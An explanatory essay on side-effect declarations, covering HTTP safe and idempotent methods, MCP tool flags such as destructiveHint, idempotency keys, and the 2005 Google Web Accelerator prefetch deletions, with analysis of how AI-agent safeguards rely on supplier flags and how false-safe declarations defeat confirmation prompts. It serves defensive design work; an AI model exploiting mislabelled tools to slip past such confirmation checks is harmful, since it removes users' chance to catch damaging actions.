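# Trusting Declared Side Effects: HTTP Safe Methods, Kubernetes Webhook Declarations and MCP Tool Annotations

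## What a side-effect declaration is and why a safeguard would rely on one

A side-effect declaration is an advance statement, by whoever supplies an operation, of what the operation will or will not change. The standard for HTTP, the protocol behind the web, defines GET requests as essentially read-only. In Kubernetes, which runs applications across a cluster of machines, whoever registers an outside service to vet changes also states whether that service changes anything itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only or destructive. In each case, a program without access to the operation's code uses the declaration to determine how cautiously to handle the operation.

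These statements have a new use in AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's project tracker and is about to call a tool named `archive_project`. A safeguard, the part of the application between the model and the tool, must decide whether to run the call, ask the user first or refuse. It has the tool's name, the arguments (a project's ID, perhaps a reason) and a flag, `destructiveHint: false`, which is the supplier's statement that the tool is not destructive.

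Profound, a marketing-software company, documents a tool with exactly this name and flag. According to its *Projects* page, `archive_project` marks a project as retired, keeps its history and is reversible, so letting that call through seems fine. But suppliers use "archive" for very different operations. Productive, which makes project-management software, documents an archive operation that also cancels upcoming bookings, puts recurring budgets on hold and records any budget still open as delivered. TeamCity, a build server, archives every subproject along with the project and by default cancels builds already in the queue, according to JetBrains' *Archiving Projects*. OpenAI warns in *Managing projects in the API platform* that nobody can restore an archived project.

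The most awkward case is a tool that also has the same name. Glama's *archive_project* page, part of a directory of MCP servers (the programs that offer tools through the protocol), reproduces the tool's source code from a server called Helios-9. The tool's only description is "Archive or unarchive a project". The code sets the project's status to archived and then marks every task in the project as done. Unarchiving makes the project active again but leaves the tasks marked as done, and the function keeps no record of which were open. The message it returns afterwards, "All project tasks archived", is wrong. The developer attached no flag to this tool, but could have written `destructiveHint: false` and quite possibly believed it was accurate.

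### Why the caller cannot just read the code

Profound runs its server on its own machines, so the agent receives only the tool's name, a schema for its arguments, a description and any flags. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in MCP generally, the model chooses and calls tools from the text that the server exposes and cannot see the implementation while it plans. *RFC 9110* (2022), the current HTTP standard, describes a server's interface as intentionally hiding the implementation, so a site's owner can rewrite everything behind an address without telling anyone.

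Published source code is of limited help to a safeguard. To compare tool descriptions with code, Shi and colleagues followed each tool's calls into its helper functions up to three levels deep, extracted the sensitive system calls and gave all of this to a language model to judge. That is reasonable for a research survey but a lot to do before a single call. A safeguard also does not generally know whether the published code is the version running on the server.

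The safeguard can then ask the user every time, refuse, confine the tool so that harm is impossible, or rely on the supplier's declaration. Relying on the declaration is by far the easiest. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) say that confirmation prompts are the most common use of the flags today. For example, a client might run a trusted server's read-only tool without asking, but show a dialog before running a destructive one.

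### Side effect, reach, declaration, enforcement

A side effect is any change an operation makes outside the answer it returns, such as a deleted record, a sent message or a payment. In 1995, Shel Kaphan of Amazon proposed a narrower definition to the HTTP working group: a change that affects the future behaviour of the server and its environment, as far as users and their software can detect it. This usefully excludes the line that nearly every operation writes to the server's own log, but it can also exclude too much. Shi and colleagues describe a tool that is described to users as a weather query but also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Much of that could go undetected by the user for a long time. It is better for a safeguard to start from the wide definition and list harmless changes, such as log lines, as exceptions.

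Reach, which engineers often call blast radius, is everything an operation changes, directly or through what it sets off. Archiving one TeamCity project, for example, affects all its subprojects. Suppliers do not always know the reach of their own operations. If a customer has set up an automation that emails clients whenever a project changes status, archiving a project also sends those emails, and the supplier does not know the automation exists.

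A declaration is a statement about an operation's side effects that the supplier makes and others read before they call it. It may be a request method, a field in a configuration file, a flag or a sentence of prose. Enforcement stops an operation from doing what its supplier declared it would not do. A database login without write permission is enforcement, because the write fails regardless of how the tool is flagged. The MCP maintainers make the same distinction between a hint and a contract, and say that if a proposed flag is valuable only when true, it belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

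### Four properties that people confuse

An operation is read-only if it changes nothing. Profound's `get_project`, which fetches a project and its tasks, is an example.

An operation is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. An idempotent operation can still be harmful. Profound correctly marks `delete_project_task` as idempotent because a second call finds nothing left to delete, but the first call permanently deletes the task without a preview.

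An operation is destructive if it removes or overwrites something that already exists. Profound's `create_project_task` only adds a task, so it is not destructive. It is not idempotent either, because adding the same task twice leaves two copies.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state. Moving a file to the trash is reversible because a click puts the file back in its folder. Sending an email destroys nothing, but it is irreversible because nobody can recall the message.

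| Operation | Read-only | Idempotent | Destructive | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profound's `get_project` | yes | yes | no | nothing to reverse |
| Profound's `create_project_task` | no | no | no | yes, by deleting the task |
| Profound's `archive_project` | no | yes | no | yes |
| Profound's `delete_project_task` | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sending an email | no | no | no | no |

The last row causes the most trouble, because MCP has no flag for reversibility and readers tend to assume `destructiveHint` covers it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the flag as marking irreversible actions. The official documentation for the protocol's C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, instead distinguishes tools that can make destructive updates from tools that make only additive ones. Under that definition, sending an email is arguably additive and so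 not destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how MCP servers and applications handle approval, uses a third, broader rule that counts sending, publishing, paying and running arbitrary commands as destructive.

Suppliers have trouble with this as well. Profound declares `update_project_task` non-destructive, but passing it a new brief (the task's working instructions) replaces the old one entirely. That is hard to call additive under the library's wording. There is no reason to suspect bad faith, since a developer who takes "destructive" to mean "deletes things" would set the same flag. But a safeguard that takes "non-destructive" to mean "loses nothing" would let an agent overwrite a page of instructions with one line.

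### The containment test

A supplier's declaration bounds an operation's side effects only if the declaration allows every side effect the operation can produce, with any arguments it accepts and in any system state it might encounter.

Shi and colleagues build the same condition into their definition of an inconsistent tool. With Φ for a tool's functionality and Ψ for its effects on its environment, a tool is inconsistent when

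(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim).

A tool's functionality has to match its declaration exactly, while its effects need only stay within what was declared. This asymmetry is right for a safeguard. If a supplier declares that a tool may delete files and it never does, the result is some unnecessary caution, but if the tool deletes files and the supplier didn't declare it, the safeguard's decision will be based on a false premise.

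An MCP flag applies to a whole tool rather than to an individual call, so it has to cover every argument the tool accepts, including those that do the most damage. Most of Profound's write tools take a `preview` argument, which is true by default. `archive_project` changes nothing when `preview` is true and retires the project when it is false. The Helios-9 tool archives or unarchives depending on one argument, and only archiving affects the tasks.

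A declaration can pass the test and still be of little use, because *D* can be enormous. If a supplier truthfully marks a tool read-only, *D* is close to empty, since the C# documentation allows such tools no side effects beyond the use of computing resources. If the supplier truthfully states that a tool makes only additive changes, *D* still contains every email, invoice, public post and new administrator account that the tool might create. The safeguard can then rule out deletion and overwriting, but very little else.

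*D* should also include any conditions on the declared effects. One tool that Shi and colleagues examined submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. Its developer promised in the description that a prompt would first ask for the user's explicit approval, but the code submits the order without asking. Submitting an order is a declared effect, but submitting one without approval falls outside the declaration. A safeguard that skipped its own prompt because the tool was supposed to have one would let the unapproved order through.

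### Two ways to be wrong

A false-safe declaration marks an operation as harmless when it is not, so the safeguard skips a confirmation prompt it would otherwise have shown. A false alarm occurs when an operation is harmless but its supplier declared nothing or overstated the danger, so the user has to answer an unnecessary prompt.

Let *p* be the chance that a call does damage, *L* the time lost if it does, *q* the chance that a user who is asked catches the mistake, and *c* the time it takes to ask. Asking is worthwhile when *pqL* > *c*. Suppose that a question takes ten seconds, that undoing an unwanted archive takes four hours, and that users always catch the mistake. Then asking is worthwhile if more than one call in 1,440 would go wrong. If one in 100 of a supplier's "safe" flags is wrong, and each wrong flag leads to a loss of this size, asking is still well worthwhile for calls flagged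 as safe.

The weak term is *q*. Someone who has clicked through fifty pointless prompts probably reads the next one less carefully, so false alarms make the prompts that matter less effective. The MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead, which limits what a program can access. A needless prompt annoys a user at once, while a false-safe declaration goes unnoticed until something is missing. Suppliers therefore hear far more about needless prompts, which probably encourages them to declare tools safe.

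### Who declares, who relies and who pays

In the `archive_project` call, the tool's supplier makes the declaration. The host, the application that runs the model and decides whether to ask the user first, relies on it. If the declaration is false, the user usually bears the loss, even though the user did not write the declaration and may never have seen it.

The same split between the party that chooses a label and the party that bears the loss appears without any agent. In the thread *De-archiving projects, misleading and destructive* on OpenAI's community forum, a user had understood, from the documentation and from a GPT model, that what OpenAI calls archiving is not deleting. The user archived a project to restructure it, then needed the data back and lost the work. Another participant could only suggest asking OpenAI's support whether a restore was possible, and complained that the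 archive button had no tooltip.

When one organisation is both supplier and user, it bears the consequences of wrong flags, so it has a reason to get them right. The MCP maintainers accordingly think that a company can base policy on flags from its internal servers, but that flags from a random server on the internet are informational at best.

The same questions apply to any system of declarations, and MCP's flag gives a first set of answers.

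What exactly does the supplier promise? With `destructiveHint: false`, that the tool's changes are only additive, and nothing about money or mail.

Under the C# documentation, a client should assume that a tool is destructive if the supplier omitted the flag. An omitted flag therefore means the opposite of an explicit "false", and software that treats a missing value as false wrongly concludes that the supplier declared the tool non-destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a study that includes a census of published MCP tools, distinguishes omitted values from false ones for each flag. Prose has no such rule for omissions. The Helios-9 developer wrote nothing about tasks, and a reader can only guess what that implies.

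Shi and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in way to check a tool's description against its code, and that the two often differ in published servers.

If the declaration is false, the host runs the call without asking the user to confirm it, and nothing in the protocol stops the call or undoes any damage.

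## What HTTP promises about safe and idempotent methods

In HTTP, the declaration is the request method, the word at the start of every request, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove something. Each method has the same meaning at every address, so a program knows how a GET ought to behave even on a site it has never visited. A site's owner commits to a method's meaning by accepting requests that use it.

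A request without a method is malformed, so this declaration can't be left out. An owner who doesn't want to promise anything can use POST, which asks the server to process the enclosed data by its own rules for that address. Other software then has to assume that the request may change something, even if it only runs a search.

### What "safe" means

Under RFC 9110, a method is safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Reasonable use should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. Four of the eight methods in RFC 9110 are safe: GET, HEAD (which fetches only the headers a GET would return), OPTIONS (which asks what the server supports) and TRACE (which asks the server to echo the request back for debugging).

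These promises concern what the client requests and expects. RFC 9110 lets the server do more in response to a safe request, even something harmful, but the client did not ask for the extra behaviour and is not accountable for it. Most servers write each request to a log, which might eventually fill the disk and crash the server. Clicking a web advertisement sends a GET, which is a safe method, but the request often charges the advertiser.

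Roy Fielding, one of the standard's main editors, defended this approach on a mailing list. Fielding (2002) wrote that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe, not its results, and that if a GET causes a loss of property, including money, the implementation is at fault, not the user. Graham Klyne had objected that a design principle has doubtful value if nobody can assess it technically. Fielding (2002) replied that the software engineering literature already defined "safe" and that he had never had trouble assessing it. But Fielding was thinking of site designers. A client cannot see into the server as they can, which is presumably why the standard leaves the judgement to the client alone, as Rose (2017) remarked in a later working-group discussion.

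A declaration passes the containment test if it allows every side effect the operation can produce. If "safe" means "changes nothing", the declaration fails for ordinary GETs, because logging and advertising charges are changes. If "safe" includes the server's freedom to do more, the declaration passes for every GET but no longer rules anything out. The definition works better as a rule about blame. That is useful to a company running a crawler, which can fetch millions of pages without being at fault for what happens. It is much less useful for a safeguard meant to protect a user's files.

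Content-editing software often puts the action in the address, as in `page?do=delete`. If the action is unsafe, RFC 9110 requires the site's owner to disable it for requests that use a safe method. Otherwise, programs that fetch every link, to check it or to build a search index, will trigger the deletion. HTTP has no mechanism that checks whether the owner has done this. A server that deletes a page in response to a GET can return the same success code as one that only displays it.

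### The standard methods compared

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent | Cacheable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current content | yes | yes | yes |
| HEAD | The headers only | yes | yes | yes |
| OPTIONS | What the server supports | yes | yes | no |
| TRACE | An echo of the request | yes | yes | no |
| QUERY (added in 2026) | The result of a query in the request body | yes | yes | yes |
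| PUT | Replace the content with this | no | yes | no |
| DELETE | Remove what is at this address | no | yes | no |
| POST | Process this data | no | no | only under conditions |
| CONNECT | Open a tunnel to another server | no | no | no |

IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) records whether each registered method is safe and whether it is idempotent. It includes obscure methods such as COPY, which is idempotent but not safe. Cacheability also depends on the response. A cache may reuse the response to a POST only if the server states how long it stays fresh and gives it the same address as the POST, and then only to answer a later GET or HEAD. In practice, most caches handle only GET and HEAD.

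Idempotence, like safety, concerns only the intended effect of a request, so the server may still log each request separately or keep a revision history.

An idempotent request can still do harm. DELETE is idempotent, like Profound's `delete_project_task`, because repeating it removes nothing more, but the first request already removes the page. A DELETE removes the connection between an address and whatever was behind it, and the server may or may not destroy the underlying data. A client that receives a success code can't tell whether the owner still has a copy, which is the same problem that "archive" caused in the project-management tools.

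PUT is idempotent too, and it can destroy a long document by replacing it with a short one. It can also have effects beyond the address in the request. For example, saving a new "current version" of an article may create a separate page for that version and add links between the two.

*Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (RFC 2616, Fielding et al., 1999), an older version of the standard, warns that a sequence of requests may not be idempotent even if every request in it is. Suppose an agent reads a stock count of 40, subtracts one and saves 39 with a PUT. Repeating that PUT leaves the count at 39. But if the application restarts the whole task after a crash, the agent reads 39 and saves 38. A safeguard that approves each request because it is idempotent would not prevent this error.

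### Who acts on the promise

RFC 9110 marks some methods as safe so that crawlers and prefetchers can work without causing harm. A crawler follows links without understanding what they do, and a prefetcher loads a page before the user has clicked anything. Both rely entirely on the site's owner having used GET correctly. Crawlers also send some unsafe requests. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers send not only GET and POST but also HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT, PATCH and DELETE. These last five make up under 1.5% of requests and come from JavaScript that runs while the crawler renders a page.

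Caches rely on the promise when they leave out requests, whereas prefetchers rely on it when they send extra ones. If a cache holds a fresh copy of a page, it answers the next GET itself, and the request never reaches the server. If an owner puts "approve this expense" behind a GET, a prefetcher may approve an expense that nobody looked at, and a cache may stop an intended approval from reaching the server.

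Joshua Allen of Microsoft (2002) proposed telling developers that systems should not rely on GET being safe, noting that most web crawlers and many caches skipped addresses with a query string, the part after a question mark. Nottingham (2002) answered that most modern caches did store such pages and that many crawlers did index them, and asked how caching and crawling could work at all if GET might not be safe. Nottingham was right that the web depends on this promise. But the crawlers Allen described added their own check for the addresses most likely to break it, and a safeguard has more reason to do the same if its failure would cause more harm than a crawler's.

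Browsers use the method to decide what to show the user and what credentials to send. RFC 9110 recommends that browsers present unsafe actions differently from safe ones, so that the user knows about an unsafe action before requesting it. This is much like an MCP host asking for confirmation before a destructive tool call.

The rule for credentials matters more. When you log in to a site, it gives your browser a cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests as proof of who you are. An attacker's page can exploit this by making your browser send a request to your bank. If the bank marks its cookie `SameSite=Lax`, the browser attaches it to a request from another site only if the request uses a safe method and takes you to the bank's page, as clicking a link does. A POST from a hidden form on the attacker's page arrives without the cookie, so the bank refuses it. Chrome has treated cookies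 with no SameSite setting as Lax since 2020.

So if the bank lets a GET move money, this protection fails. The attacker only needs you to click a link, and the browser will attach the cookie because GET is supposed to be harmless. Falsely declaring the request safe skips a warning and also gives the attacker's request your authority. Rules that restrict an AI agent to GET requests also depend on GET being harmless.

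### What happens when a reply goes missing

Automatic retries depend on idempotence. Suppose a client is correcting invoice 88 and sends a PUT with the complete invoice, now for €500.

1. The server saves the invoice, but the connection drops before the reply reaches the client.
2. The client does not know whether the request or the reply went missing.
3. The client opens a new connection and sends the identical PUT.
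4. If the first request got through, the server replaces the invoice with an identical one. If it didn't, the server saves the correction now. Either way, invoice 88 is for €500.

Retrying a PUT can overwrite someone else's edit. If a colleague changes the invoice to €450 between the two attempts, the retry sets it back to €500 and the colleague's change is lost, although PUT is still idempotent in the standard's sense. The client can prevent this by making the PUT conditional on the invoice still being the version it last read. The retry then fails if anything has changed the invoice, including the client's own first attempt, and the client has to check the invoice before continuing.

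Now suppose the client sends a POST to create an invoice, and the reply is lost in the same way. The client cannot tell whether the request got through. Retrying could create a second invoice and perhaps bill the customer twice, while giving up could leave no invoice. RFC 9110 therefore advises clients not to retry such requests automatically unless they know that the request is actually idempotent or can find out that the server never applied the original. Proxies, which pass requests between client and server, must never retry such requests automatically.

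The 2014 version of the advice to clients was stricter. It required that browsers and other user agents "MUST NOT" retry a non-idempotent request without such knowledge, as Nottingham noted in a 2016 draft on retries, whereas RFC 9110 uses "SHOULD NOT". In practice, many GET requests had side effects, and some sites worked only if browsers retried POST requests. Nottingham concluded that an application cannot rely on the rules to guarantee that a request won't be repeated, and has to detect duplicates itself if they matter.

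An idempotency key lets a client retry a POST without repeating its effect. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose a standard form for it in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*. The client generates a random value and sends it in a header with the POST, and the server records it. If the reply is lost, the client sends the same POST with the same key. The server recognises the key, does not create another invoice, and responds as it would for a request that has already succeeded.

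If the first request is still running, the server should return a 409 error, meaning that nothing is wrong with the client's request but it has to wait. If the client reuses the key with different content, the server should return a 422 error. The server can detect this by storing a fingerprint of the original content, such as a checksum.

The key is more than a declaration because the server uses it to prevent the duplicate. But a server that ignores the header will create the second invoice, so Jena and colleagues warn that a client cannot assume support without prior knowledge. Servers may also let keys expire, after which a late retry looks like a new request.

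Idempotency keys work only if the client reuses the same key when it retries. If an agent's software generates a new key after a timeout, the server can't connect the two attempts. A key also can't prevent an unwanted invoice, only duplicates of it. The same limit applies to MCP's `idempotentHint`, whose name comes from this tradition.

The header is not yet a standard. The first draft, *The Idempotency HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2020), appeared in November 2020. The eighth revision of the working group's version, dated 22 October 2026, is still a draft and expires in April 2027. The wording for what a server should return to a retry is still under discussion. Stripe and Adyen already use a header with the proposed name, PayPal calls its header `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square recommends putting the key in the request body. For now, client developers have to read each supplier's documentation,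 and a program has no general rule to follow when it calls an unfamiliar service.

### QUERY, a safe method with a body

QUERY became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards track, in June 2026 as RFC 10008. InfoQ (2026) describes it as the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010. PATCH makes partial changes to a resource and is neither safe nor idempotent.

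The QUERY method gives clients a good way to run a long or complicated search, which HTTP previously lacked. GET puts the search terms in the URL, which may exceed a length limit the client doesn't know in advance and may end up in logs and bookmarks. Many developers therefore used POST, which has room for the terms in its body. But as Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) explain in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, nothing in a POST request shows that it is a harmless search unless you already know the particular server.

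A QUERY request carries the search in its body, and its method marks the request as safe and idempotent. A client can therefore repeat it after a dropped connection, and a cache can store the response. Caching takes more work than for GET because the cache has to read the whole body to tell whether two searches are the same. The server may also create a temporary address where the client can fetch the results later. This is allowed because the client isn't asking to change what it is searching.

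The main benefit of QUERY for a safeguard is fewer false alarms. A search sent as POST looks the same as a payment, so a cautious safeguard has to ask about both, but it can let a QUERY through if it trusts the server. It still needs that trust because Reschke and colleagues give SQL, the standard database language, as an example of a format a server might accept, and SQL can delete records as well as find them. Only the server can refuse a delete command sent in a QUERY. A safeguard that scans addresses for phrases like `do=delete` would miss it because the command is in the body.

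Before a page from one site can send a QUERY to another, the browser sends a preliminary request to check whether the other site permits it. The browser skips this step for an ordinary GET and for an ordinary form sent by POST, so the exempt methods are evidently not the same as the safe methods.

### How the wording changed between 1999 and 2022

In 1996, Fielding told developers that the passage on safe methods had been in the specification, in one form or another, since Tim Berners-Lee's original discussion document for HTTP/1.0. He said the passage was legalese that protected users whatever a site's developer intended. In the 1997 text, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, GET and HEAD "should never" signify an action other than retrieval.

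In 1999, RFC 2616 replaced "should never" with "SHOULD NOT". It called GET and HEAD "safe" and separately advised that OPTIONS and TRACE should have no side effects. It already made the point about accountability, but referred to the user rather than the client. It also acknowledged that nobody can ensure a GET has no side effects, and that some sites consider them a feature. The World Wide Web Consortium's later guidance was simpler. *URIs, Addressability, and the use of HTTP GET and POST* (Jacobs, 2004) recommended GET for safe operations such as simple queries and POST where a request might change something.

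Internet standards define "SHOULD NOT" in a way that allows for valid reasons to do the thing anyway, as Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*. This came up because Google's Web Accelerator, a prefetcher, was following "delete this" links inside password-protected applications, and their developers were being told that they had broken the standard.

In RFC 7231, *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, Fielding and Reschke (2014) redefined "safe" in terms of what the client requests and expects, rather than a convention about what GET should not do, and extended the term to all four methods. The document also requires resource owners to disable actions like `do=delete` under safe methods, and this requirement is a "MUST", which allows no exceptions. RFC 9110 kept both the definition and the requirement in 2022. Although the definition makes a weaker promise, the rule is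 stricter for the owners most likely to break it. That rule would have settled Willison's argument had it existed in 2005.

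## Google Web Accelerator in 2005 and the links that deleted data

In May 2005, Google Web Accelerator deleted data belonging to people who had installed it. The program sent only GET requests, which HTTP defines as safe, but some websites deleted data when they received one. Six months later, developers were still arguing about whose fault this was.

On 4 May, Google released a test version of Google Web Accelerator, a free add-on for Internet Explorer and Firefox on Windows. Neowin's *google web accelerator beta for broadband users* reproduces Google's launch description. The program sent page requests through Google's machines, kept copies of frequently viewed pages, compressed data and fetched some pages in advance. This last feature, prefetching, caused the deletions. While you read a page, the program downloaded the pages it linked to, so that they would open at once if you clicked.

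### The disappearing Backpack pages

On 5 May, a few users of Backpack, an online organiser that the Chicago company 37signals had launched that week, reported that their pages were disappearing. In *Google Web Accelerator*, a post on the company's weblog the next day, Jason (2005) wrote that this had stumped the staff until they discovered that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page, including ones like "delete this" and "cancel that".

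Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, said the company blocked the program within 30 minutes of working this out, as Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*. The program labelled its early requests with the header `X-Moz: prefetch`, so a server could easily detect them and answer with a 403 ("forbidden") error. 37signals published code for doing this, and other developers wrote versions for Apache, PHP and ColdFusion.

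padawan.info's *GWA is the new net SUV* also gives a recipe for refusing all requests from Google's range of network addresses, but warns that Google could easily change the range. One commenter under Jason's post saw a possible problem with refusing at all. If the program stored the refusal, a user who later clicked "delete" on purpose might get the stored error instead of a deletion. Nobody in the thread answered.

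The number of people who lost data is unknown. Jason wrote of "a few people", and Hicks wrote that "a few users" had complained about deleted accounts in Backpack and Basecamp, the company's project-management software. One commenter said the program had deleted important sales leads from a company database through an internal administration page. Jason did not report how many pages Backpack's users lost or whether the company restored them.

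Some people tried to reproduce the deletions and could not. One commenter ran the program on several administration pages with "delete" links, and later on a test copy of the database tool phpMyAdmin, and lost nothing. Another insisted for three days that the program fetched only links that a site's developer had marked for prefetching. That was a reasonable reading of Google's help page, but the commenter then conceded that it was mostly wrong.

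Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the program ignored links with a question mark in the address, because developers typically used those for functions like deletion. This probably explains the difference, since the program would skip `index.php?action=delete&id=2` but fetch `/delete/2/`. The commenter whose tests had failed suspected that the affected sites used the newer style of address, without question marks. That fits the evidence, although another commenter believed that the program fetched addresses with question marks too. Mayer conceded that Google's assumption about the question mark might be wrong.

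The question-mark rule also made odd distinctions. *Google Web Accelerator Debate* compares two links in a shopping cart. The rule protects `/delete.php?item=socks`, which removes one pair of socks, but not `/delete.php`, which removes everything.

Google stopped offering the program for download on 11 May, saying it had reached its maximum number of users, according to The Register's *Google puts the brake on Web Accelerator* (2005). By then the program was also sometimes showing people pages stored for other users. Neowin's *Google puts brakes on Accelerator* reported that Google denied security fears were behind the decision, and a source quoted in Battelle Media's *Google Is Not Limitless* (2005) said the company had run out of bandwidth. The deletions may have had nothing to do with the decision.

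### How reading a page deleted it

The deletion needed no click.

1. A user logs in to a site, and the browser sends the login cookie with every later request.
2. The user opens a page that has a "delete" link. The link consists of an ordinary address and a short piece of JavaScript that asks "Are you sure?" when someone clicks.
3. The accelerator collects the addresses on the page and sends a GET to each of them, along with the user's cookie.
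4. The server receives a request for the "delete" address from a user with permission to delete, so it deletes the item.
5. The user is still reading and finds out later.

The browser runs the confirmation when someone clicks the link. The accelerator fetched the link's address without a click, so the confirmation never appeared. The server received the same GET whether or not anyone had answered "yes", so the login was the only protection against an unconfirmed request.

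Logins did not stop the accelerator either, because it ran on the user's own computer and used the user's session. Mike Rumble, a web programmer in Britain, told Hicks that it made Apple's webmail unusable. Every time he signed in, it appeared to fetch the "sign out" link and end his session. The request could only have signed him out if it carried his login. In a later privacy notice, Google (2005) said that it temporarily stored cookies from other sites that users' requests needed.

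### Why nobody had noticed

Sites had used GET for deletions long before 2005, and crawlers had already exposed the problem on some of them. ImperialViolet (2005), the blog of a Google employee outside the accelerator team, describes an early wiki with a "Delete this page" link on every page. Google's crawler followed the links and deleted the site. Its owner asked Google to restore it, and the blogger believed that Google had recovered the pages from its crawl data.

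According to ImperialViolet, developers put the links that deleted data behind login pages instead of no longer using GET for deletions. Crawlers have no accounts, so the deletions stopped.

37signals had a similar warning. David Heinemeier Hansson, one of its developers and the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, had earlier written a wiki program called Instiki, whose "Revert" link used GET. A commenter on dhh.dk's *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall* recalled that search crawlers had kept triggering the link and rolling pages back. Instiki kept the old versions, however. Heinemeier Hansson nevertheless wrote, under Jason's post, that areas behind a login used to be safe from crawlers, and that many developers had considered this a good enough reason to depart from the standard.

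The "delete" links had failed the containment test from the start, but the login kept out crawlers and the confirmation caught accidental clicks, so almost everyone who requested the address meant to delete something. Several years without an accident were therefore little evidence that the operation's declaration was true. The accelerator had a person's permissions but requested links automatically, as a crawler does. AI agents often work the same way, so a safeguard should not rely on a tool's clean record with human users.

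### Who should bear the loss

Several commenters on Jason's post relied on RFC 2616, the HTTP standard at the time, under which users were not accountable for side effects they had not requested. They argued that the accelerator was acting for the user, so the site that had put a deletion behind a GET was responsible, but assigning responsibility did not restore the missing pages.

Those who blamed the sites had a strong argument, because only a site's developer knows which links delete something, and the developer can fix the problem once for all current and future prefetchers and crawlers. Mark Nottingham, the caching specialist who had defended safe GETs in 2002, commented that prefetching did not disrespect developers because the web was designed to work this way, and that a properly designed application would have no trouble.

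*Google Web Accelerator == Pitiless Enforcer of Web Design Patterns* also defends Google, arguing that common usage is wrong wherever it conflicts with the standard. But it concedes that any web developer with ten minutes' experience could have told you that sites did not follow the standard. If so, Google's developers knew too and released the program anyway, which makes it hard to justify leaving the whole loss to the sites or their users.

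Willison defended the sites, arguing that "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions and that hiding dangerous links behind a login was an acceptable compromise. He changed his mind after commenters pointed out that a hostile page could use a visitor's login to trigger the same links, even without the accelerator. He still thought the wording allowed exceptions for people who had considered the matter carefully, but he thought anyone who had forgotten about attackers and prefetching caches had not considered it carefully enough.

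Few developers seem to have considered this decision. One professional web developer commented that it had never occurred to him to read the HTTP standard, and that he had never seen its advice on GET and POST anywhere else. Even developers who did consider it were weighing a risk to someone else's data. If making an exception to a safety rule is the developer's decision, the developer should bear the loss when it goes wrong, so even the strongest version of Willison's argument leaves the loss with the sites.

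Bicking argued in *Breaking the Web We Have* that the accelerator was broken, regardless of the standard, because it broke things that had worked before. Bicking gave two reasons why Google should have foreseen this. HTML had no way to make an ordinary link send a POST, so developers who wanted a link had used GET. And Mozilla's browser already prefetched pages without trouble, because it fetched mainly the links that a site's developer had marked for prefetching.

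This is the better argument about the first few days. Before 4 May, 37signals could not have known that such a program was about to arrive, while Google could have tested it on popular applications, including its own. One commenter pointed out that Blogger, which Google owned, deleted comments through a plain link. The question-mark rule is also evidence against Google. It was a guess at which links were dangerous, and the company would not have needed it if it had believed that GET requests were always safe.

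Prefetching also had little benefit. *Prefetching (again)* (Nottingham, 2005) recalls that it was one of the biggest research topics in web caching in the late 1990s, and that CacheFlow sold a cache that did it, amid some controversy. After long experience, the industry concluded that prefetching wasn't worth the overhead for ordinary shared caches, and CacheFlow eventually moved into security appliances.

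Nottingham thought prefetching was worthwhile when done in cooperation with the pages' publisher. He had helped build a system at a large financial company that fetched multi-megabyte documents in advance, so staff could open them while a customer was on the phone. In such an arrangement, the publisher chooses what to fetch and has good reason to leave out anything dangerous.

ilia.ws' *google web accelerator and the dangers of prefetching* gives an example of a visit in which the user looked at 2 pages and the accelerator downloaded 80. Suppose that this saved one second on each of the 2 pages, and that recreating a deleted page takes ten minutes. The program then does more harm than good if more than one such visit in 300 deletes a page. For someone who works all day in an application with a "delete" link on every screen, it would lose by a wide margin.

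Google should therefore have borne most of the early losses, and developers should have borne the losses from any links they left in place after May. In *google web accelerator vs rails*, Ascher (2005) also wanted both sides to change. He hoped that Google would make the program less destructive for users' sake while still following the standard, and that the Rails developers would find a way around the standard's limitations. Heinemeier Hansson asked Google to recall the program, as a carmaker would recall a faulty car. A recall would have cost Google little because, as a commenter noted, the program could update itself.

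### A GET with an innocent side effect

Some side effects are hard to move out of GET. People want webmail to mark a message as read when they open it, and pressing a "mark as read" button each time would be tiresome. But when a prefetcher requests every message in the inbox, the site marks them all as read although nobody has read them. Willison raised this problem in November 2005, using messages on the photo site Flickr as his example, and Bicking (2005) made the same point about email in *Google at it again*.

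Marking a message as read when it is requested isn't an obvious misuse of GET. It was fair to assume that a request meant someone was looking at the message until programs began requesting messages in advance. A site can instead wait until the message is on the screen and then send a separate POST to mark it as read. But its developers have to foresee the problem, and losing track of which messages a user has read will never look as serious to them as a deletion.

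### The October release

Google released the program again in October 2005. On 25 October, Andrews (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, told the WordPress mailing list that the new version did not identify itself in the request header, so blocking it with a 403 response would no longer work. Bicking said the same that day.

The block worked only as long as Google chose to label its requests with a header, so anyone who had relied on it since May was unprotected again. A commenter had warned in May that other programs could follow links with a user's cookies and send no such header. Backpack had already stopped using GET for changes, so 37signals had not relied on the block.

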